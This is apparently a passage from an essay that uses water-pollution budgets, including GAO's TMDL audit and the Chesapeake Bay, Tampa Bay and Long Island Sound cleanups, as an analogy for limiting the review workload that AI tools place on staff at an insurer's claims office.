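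Officials didn't know whether the targets had been met for 36% of the TMDLs with point sources and 48% of those with nonpoint sources. They could confirm success for only about 53% and 10%, respectively. If every unknown case were a success, those figures would rise to 89% and 58%. The two kinds of source would have similar success rates only if almost all the unknown nonpoint cases had succeeded and almost all the unknown point-source cases had failed, which is hard to believe.

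The law explains most of the gap. A factory needs a permit, and the state can write its share into that permit. No federal permit covers ordinary farm runoff, so states mostly offer farmers money to change their practices. In one California plan, point sources could discharge at most 5.5 pounds of nitrogen a day, while nonpoint sources, which the federal government couldn't compel, together had to cut their load by 90%, from 84 pounds to 8.5. Officials considered willing landowners helpful for nearly every TMDL, but only 36% of the TMDLs had them, and only 14% had enough funding.

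The point-source result is also less impressive than it looks, because many sources may have met their targets without doing anything new. In a 2009 EPA study cited by GAO, 68% of 399 shares for individual point sources already matched the source's existing permit. Similarly, compliance by all ten tools in the claims office would mean little if most of them never came close to their limits.

GAO also asked three water experts to examine 25 of the plans, a sample too small to represent all TMDLs. The experts found that 17 plans did not show that addressing the identified causes would restore the water. Twelve gave vague or no information about who should do what, and 15 lacked features to help ensure that the plan would be revised if it failed. Alabama, for example, wrote a plan to raise the oxygen level in a creek where its own samples had found no violation of the oxygen standard. The experts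 thought the state might have overlooked other causes of the damage, such as low flow. An insurer could make this kind of mistake if its reviewers were missing errors because nobody had taught them the new policy terms, and it responded by cutting their workload.

GAO recommended that the EPA require better plans by regulation. The EPA had tried this in 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, Congress temporarily blocked money for the new rule, and the agency withdrew it in 2003 before it took effect. In 2020 the EPA told GAO that it didn't think it had the authority to issue such regulations. GAO disagreed and still listed the recommendation as open in its December 2024 update. GAO had also suggested that Congress reconsider the voluntary approach to runoff, but closed that item in 2017 because Congress had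 done nothing. The EPA carried out three other recommendations, on consistent reviews, grants and missing data.

The audit's percentages are from 2013 and may be out of date. Newer evidence comes from the Chesapeake Bay, where the EPA itself wrote the budget and demanded much more from the states.

### The Chesapeake Bay budget

Rivers from six states and Washington, D.C., drain into the Chesapeake Bay. Nitrogen and phosphorus from sewage, fertilizer and manure feed algae, which use up oxygen when they decompose. Sediment clouds the water and keeps light from underwater grasses. The states and the federal government agreed in 1987 to cut nutrients by 40% by 2000, but they missed that deadline and another in 2010.

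On December 29, 2010, the EPA set a TMDL for the whole Bay. Its *Chesapeake Bay Total Maximum Daily Load (TMDL)* gave the states until 2017 to have measures in place for 60% of the reductions and until 2025 for all of them. Each state wrote a plan for its share, and since 2012 has also set short-term goals every two years, which the EPA evaluates. If a state fell behind, the EPA could respond with "backstops", such as stricter limits on the state's permitted sources.

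The Chesapeake Bay Program, the partnership that runs the cleanup, measures progress from 2009. Its estimates for 2025 are as follows.

| Pollutant (million pounds per year) | 2009 | 2025 | Goal | Share of the planned cut achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
| Phosphorus | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment | 18,800 | 17,600 | 18,600 | 100% |

The three percentages are not equally impressive, because the sediment goal required a cut of only about 1%, while the nitrogen goal required 26%. The 15% cut in nitrogen achieved by 2025 fell far short of the goal but was still larger in relative terms than the sediment cut.

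Upgrades to sewage plants supplied 64% of the nitrogen reduction since 2009. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *2024 Progress Overview* (2025) gives estimates for each kind of source a year earlier, when the overall nitrogen figure was 59%.

| Source of nitrogen (million pounds per year) | 2009 | 2024 | Interim target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 122.0 | 116.4 | 81.9 |
| Developed land | 38.3 | 39.3 | 37.2 |
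| Wastewater | 56.1 | 27.1 | about 31 |

Sewage plants had cut their nitrogen by half, exceeding their target. Farms had achieved about a seventh of their planned cut, and the load from towns and suburbs had grown. Total nitrogen was still 32 million pounds above the goal, so the states would have missed it even if they had closed every sewage plant.

Past progress is therefore a poor guide to the future. From 2009 to 2025 the nitrogen load fell by an average of 2.8 million pounds a year, and at that rate the states would reach the goal in about 12 years. But sources other than sewage plants accounted for only about 1 million pounds of that yearly reduction. If the plants can't cut much further and the other sources continue at their average rate, reaching the goal will take about 33 years. The other sources may be improving on that rate, since the Chesapeake Bay Program reports that the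 largest reductions between 2020 and 2025 came from farms and stormwater.

The federal backstops had less effect than their design suggested. In 2019 Pennsylvania and New York submitted plans that would have missed the states' nitrogen targets even if fully carried out. The EPA's *Key Developments in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed* (2026) shows that both states later amended their plans. In 2023 the EPA settled a lawsuit over its oversight of Pennsylvania, agreeing among other things to publish regular updates on how it checked permitted sources. Jon Mueller, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argues in Inside Climate News' *After Missing 2025 Goals, Chesapeake Bay Leaders Agree on Longer Timeline* that the agency "has refused to use any" of its backstop powers over the missed 2025 deadline.

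In December 2025 the states and the federal government signed a new agreement to revise the targets by 2030 and meet them by 2040. Don Boesch, a marine scientist at the University of Maryland, told Inside Climate News that adding 15 years after 38 years of trying "stretches credibility". The federal role has since become less certain. Azhar (2026), in *Chesapeake Bay Restoration Obstructed by Federal Policy Shift, Tribal Withdrawal*, reported that an executive order had raised questions about the partnership's future. Willis (2026), in *After Trump order targeted Chesapeake Bay cleanup, feds say they remain committed*, reported that federal regulators said in November that they remained committed.

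### Modeled reductions and measured water

The percentages for the Bay come from a computer model. States report what they and their farmers have done, such as planting cover crops or fencing cattle out of streams. The model assigns each practice an expected reduction and estimates the load that reaches the Bay. For farms, the results therefore depend largely on which practices people reported and how well those practices were expected to work.

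Independent scientists who advise the program compared these estimates with measurements in nine major rivers. The Scientific and Technical Advisory Committee's *Achieving Water Quality Goals in the Chesapeake Bay* (2024), a summary of their 2023 evaluation, reports that the model showed phosphorus falling in eight of the nine rivers between 1985 and 2021, but measurements showed a long-term decline in only three.

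The scientists distinguish two problems. The first is an implementation gap, in which too few landowners adopt the practices. By the model's estimate, nonpoint sources cut their nitrogen by less than 6 million pounds between 2009 and 2022, and more than 50 million pounds of cuts were still needed. The second is a response gap, in which the practices people do adopt reduce pollution less than expected. Even if a program's records show that enough landowners have adopted the practices, the response gap can still be large.

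Stephenson (2023), in *Watershed Findings and Implications of the STAC CESR Report*, explains how the model can give too much credit. Suppose two farmers each have 100 acres of pasture. One loses 10 pounds of nitrogen per acre and the other 30, but the model uses the average of 20 for both. A practice that removes half the nitrogen earns a credit of 1,000 pounds on either farm, but it removes 500 pounds on the first and 1,500 on the second. If the farmer who loses less nitrogen is more willing to take part, as Stephenson suggests, the program will record twice the reduction it achieves.

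Other changes can also cancel out the benefit of the practices. In Smith Creek, a showcase for the program, the number of practices quadrupled over three decades, but the number of farm animals also grew and the measured nitrogen load increased.

Some reductions may be real but delayed. In *The nonpoint source challenge*, Easton, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) list nutrients left in the environment from earlier years, which can hide the effect of recent work, as one possible reason for the gap between model and measurement. Others are practices whose effects were overestimated, areas that receive far more nutrients than they export, and the difficulty of changing behavior through voluntary programs. The advisory committee agrees that delays matter but doesn't think they explain the whole gap. The evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributes, so it would be wrong to treat all of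 it as false credit.

More of the Bay's open water now meets the oxygen standard, but on average less than 3% of the deep channel does. Warmer water has offset an estimated 6% to 34% of the improvement that nitrogen cuts would have brought. In Mattawoman Creek, which is shallow and tidal, the benefit took several years to appear. Algae declined only after nutrient levels had been low for some time, and then the clearer water let underwater grasses grow back.

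*Chesapeake Bay gets its best grade in 40 years* (Spiegel, 2026) reports that the Bay received a C+ in the 2026 report card from the University of Maryland Center for Environmental Science. The numbers of people and farm animals have grown during the cleanup, so the Bay would probably be in worse condition without it. The budget seems to have helped, but by less than the model's percentages suggest.

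A budget can also depend on a safeguard that nobody counted. For decades, the reservoir behind the Conowingo Dam trapped pollutants flowing down the Susquehanna River. As the reservoir filled up, it stopped trapping them, and the partners needed a separate plan for about 6 million pounds of pollutants. Similarly, an insurer's accounts department may catch some wrong payments that the claims team misses. If the accounts staff get their own AI tools and have less time to catch these mistakes, more errors will reach claimants even though nothing in the claims office has changed.

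### Tampa Bay and Long Island Sound

Tampa Bay in Florida recovered much further than the Chesapeake. In the 1970s, poorly treated sewage fed so much algae that seagrass on the bottom died for lack of light. Florida required sewage plants to remove most of the nitrogen from their discharges. In the 1990s, local governments and companies, including an electric utility and fertilizer producers, formed a consortium that agreed to hold the total nitrogen load steady as the population grew. They later divided the load among themselves, and regulators accepted the result.

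The partners judged their success mainly by the area of seagrass, which the regional water authority maps from aerial photographs about every two years. It grew from roughly 22,000 acres in 1982 to more than 40,000 in 2014, above the goal of 38,000, but then fell to about 30,000 in 2022. Suspected causes include algal blooms, heavy rain and warm water. In 2021 a leaking reservoir at Piney Point, a former fertilizer plant, led to the release of about 200 million gallons of polluted water into the bay, but the decline had begun several years earlier. Because the partners tracked seagrass as well as the nitrogen load, they could see that the recovery had not lasted.

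The main concern in Long Island Sound, between Connecticut and New York, was that the water had too little oxygen for fish in late summer. In 2000, the two states adopted a TMDL that called for a 58.5% cut in nitrogen from human sources by 2014. Most of the cut had to come from sewage plants. New York City rebuilt several of its plants, while Connecticut set a joint limit for 79 plants and let those that discharged less than their share sell credits to those that discharged more. The plants reached their target a few years late.

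The states also measure oxygen in the Sound every summer. The area with too little oxygen averaged just over 200 square miles from 1987 to 1999 and has been about half that in recent years. This area varies greatly with the weather, so one good summer is weak evidence of lasting improvement. Many small bays along the shore remain in poor condition, partly because of nitrogen from household septic systems and lawns, which the sewage plants' permits don't cover.

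Both places had a fairly small number of large sources to begin with, a shared budget for those sources, and an outcome that could be measured in the water. The Chesapeake also had a shared budget and extensive monitoring, and its sewage plants cut nitrogen by about half, roughly as much as those around Long Island Sound. The biggest difference was probably in the remaining sources. Permits could cover most of the nitrogen cuts that Long Island Sound needed, while farms and developed land supplied about 60% of the nitrogen entering the Chesapeake in 2022. But three cases are too few to separate this explanation from others, such as differences in size, depth and politics.

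### Registered tools and everyday use

If registered AI deployments behave like point sources and everyday staff use of AI behaves like runoff, an organization should expect its limits to work well for registered tools and should worry most about unregistered use.

How serious this is depends on how much of the checking comes from everyday use. In the claims office, everyday use accounts for 480 of the 2,880 minutes of daily checking, or 17%. The office is therefore closer to Long Island Sound than to the Chesapeake, and limits on its ten registered tools can bring it back within its allocation of 2,700 minutes. If staff instead did most of their AI work in general-purpose assistants, everyday use might take 1,800 minutes and registered tools only 1,080. Removing the same excess of 180 minutes would then mean cutting the registered tools' minutes by a sixth. If everyday use alone grew beyond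 2,700 minutes, switching off every registered tool would not be enough.

An organization can address this in a way that a water regulator usually can't. It can provide an approved assistant that logs each output sent to a colleague for checking, and require staff to use it for work. The committee could then measure and limit much of the runoff as if it came from a pipe.

Regulators have tried a version of this with rain that runs off streets. Many cities need permits for the storm sewers that collect it, and the results have been modest. In the 2009 study that GAO cites, regulators had not yet made the permit changes that 21% of the point-source shares required, and all of those shares were for city stormwater or sewer overflows. In the Chesapeake watershed, nitrogen from developed land has increased since 2009. The insurer would likewise get a count from the company assistant but no reduction.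 Somebody would still have to decide which uses to restrict, or redesign the assistant so that its outputs take less time to check.

Measurement can also conflict with privacy. GAO found that a 2008 law prevented the US Department of Agriculture from revealing where it had paid for conservation projects on farms, so the EPA couldn't match the projects to polluted rivers. Employees may have good reasons to object to a record of everything they ask an AI assistant, so the insurer could record only the number and type of outputs for each team, which is enough to estimate the review load. The logs would miss any AI use on adjusters' own phones, so the insurer would still need staff diaries.

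The insurer can also learn whether a limit works sooner than a watershed program can, because a field may release old nutrients for years after the farmer starts managing it differently. The committee could try a limit for two weeks and then adjust it, although a test that short would miss any recovery of lost skill.

The EPA's backstops required a later decision to use them, but an insurer's could be automatic. For example, if reviewers fall below the minimum catch rate in a test, the office could automatically pause its lowest-priority tools until the reviewers pass again. The rule should also cover everyday use, so that cuts aren't limited to the registered tools.

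### Reviews that exist only on paper

A response gap like the Chesapeake's could easily occur in an office. The insurer can count completed reviews much as the states count fenced streams, but both counts record only what people reported doing.

Suppose the office processes 1,000 outputs a day, 50 of them faulty, and an earlier test found that reviewers catch 80% of errors. If reviewers approve or reject every output, the committee's spreadsheet will show 1,000 outputs reviewed, 40 faulty ones stopped and 10 let through. But if reviewers approved 300 without reading them, and the errors were spread evenly, they stopped only 28 faulty outputs and let 22 through. That is more than twice the number in the spreadsheet, and no entry there would look unusual.

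A ceiling on review time can encourage less careful review. An owner who has to cut a tool's review time from 240 minutes to 222 might add a button that approves 20 outputs at once. The time stamps would show that the tool had met its limit, but a new seeded-error test would expose the problem.

Stephenson's example of the two farms also applies to offices. A team that likes careful work may volunteer for a second review of its outputs, even though its tool makes few mistakes. If the committee assumes that a second review helps every team equally, it will overestimate what this one achieves. It should first find out where the most harmful errors get through and put the extra reviewers there, even if that team is reluctant.

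The advisory committee recommends holding governments more accountable for measured results and less for the number of practices installed. It also suggests paying landowners for the pollution they prevent. An insurer could similarly reward departments for sending fewer faulty outputs to claimants. Where departments share reviewers, no department controls what share of errors the reviewers catch, so the reward would have to depend on how often each department's own tools are wrong. A reward for the number of errors found would be easier to calculate, but reviewers could earn it by flagging trivial mistakes, and a department might have less reason to fix a bad tool.
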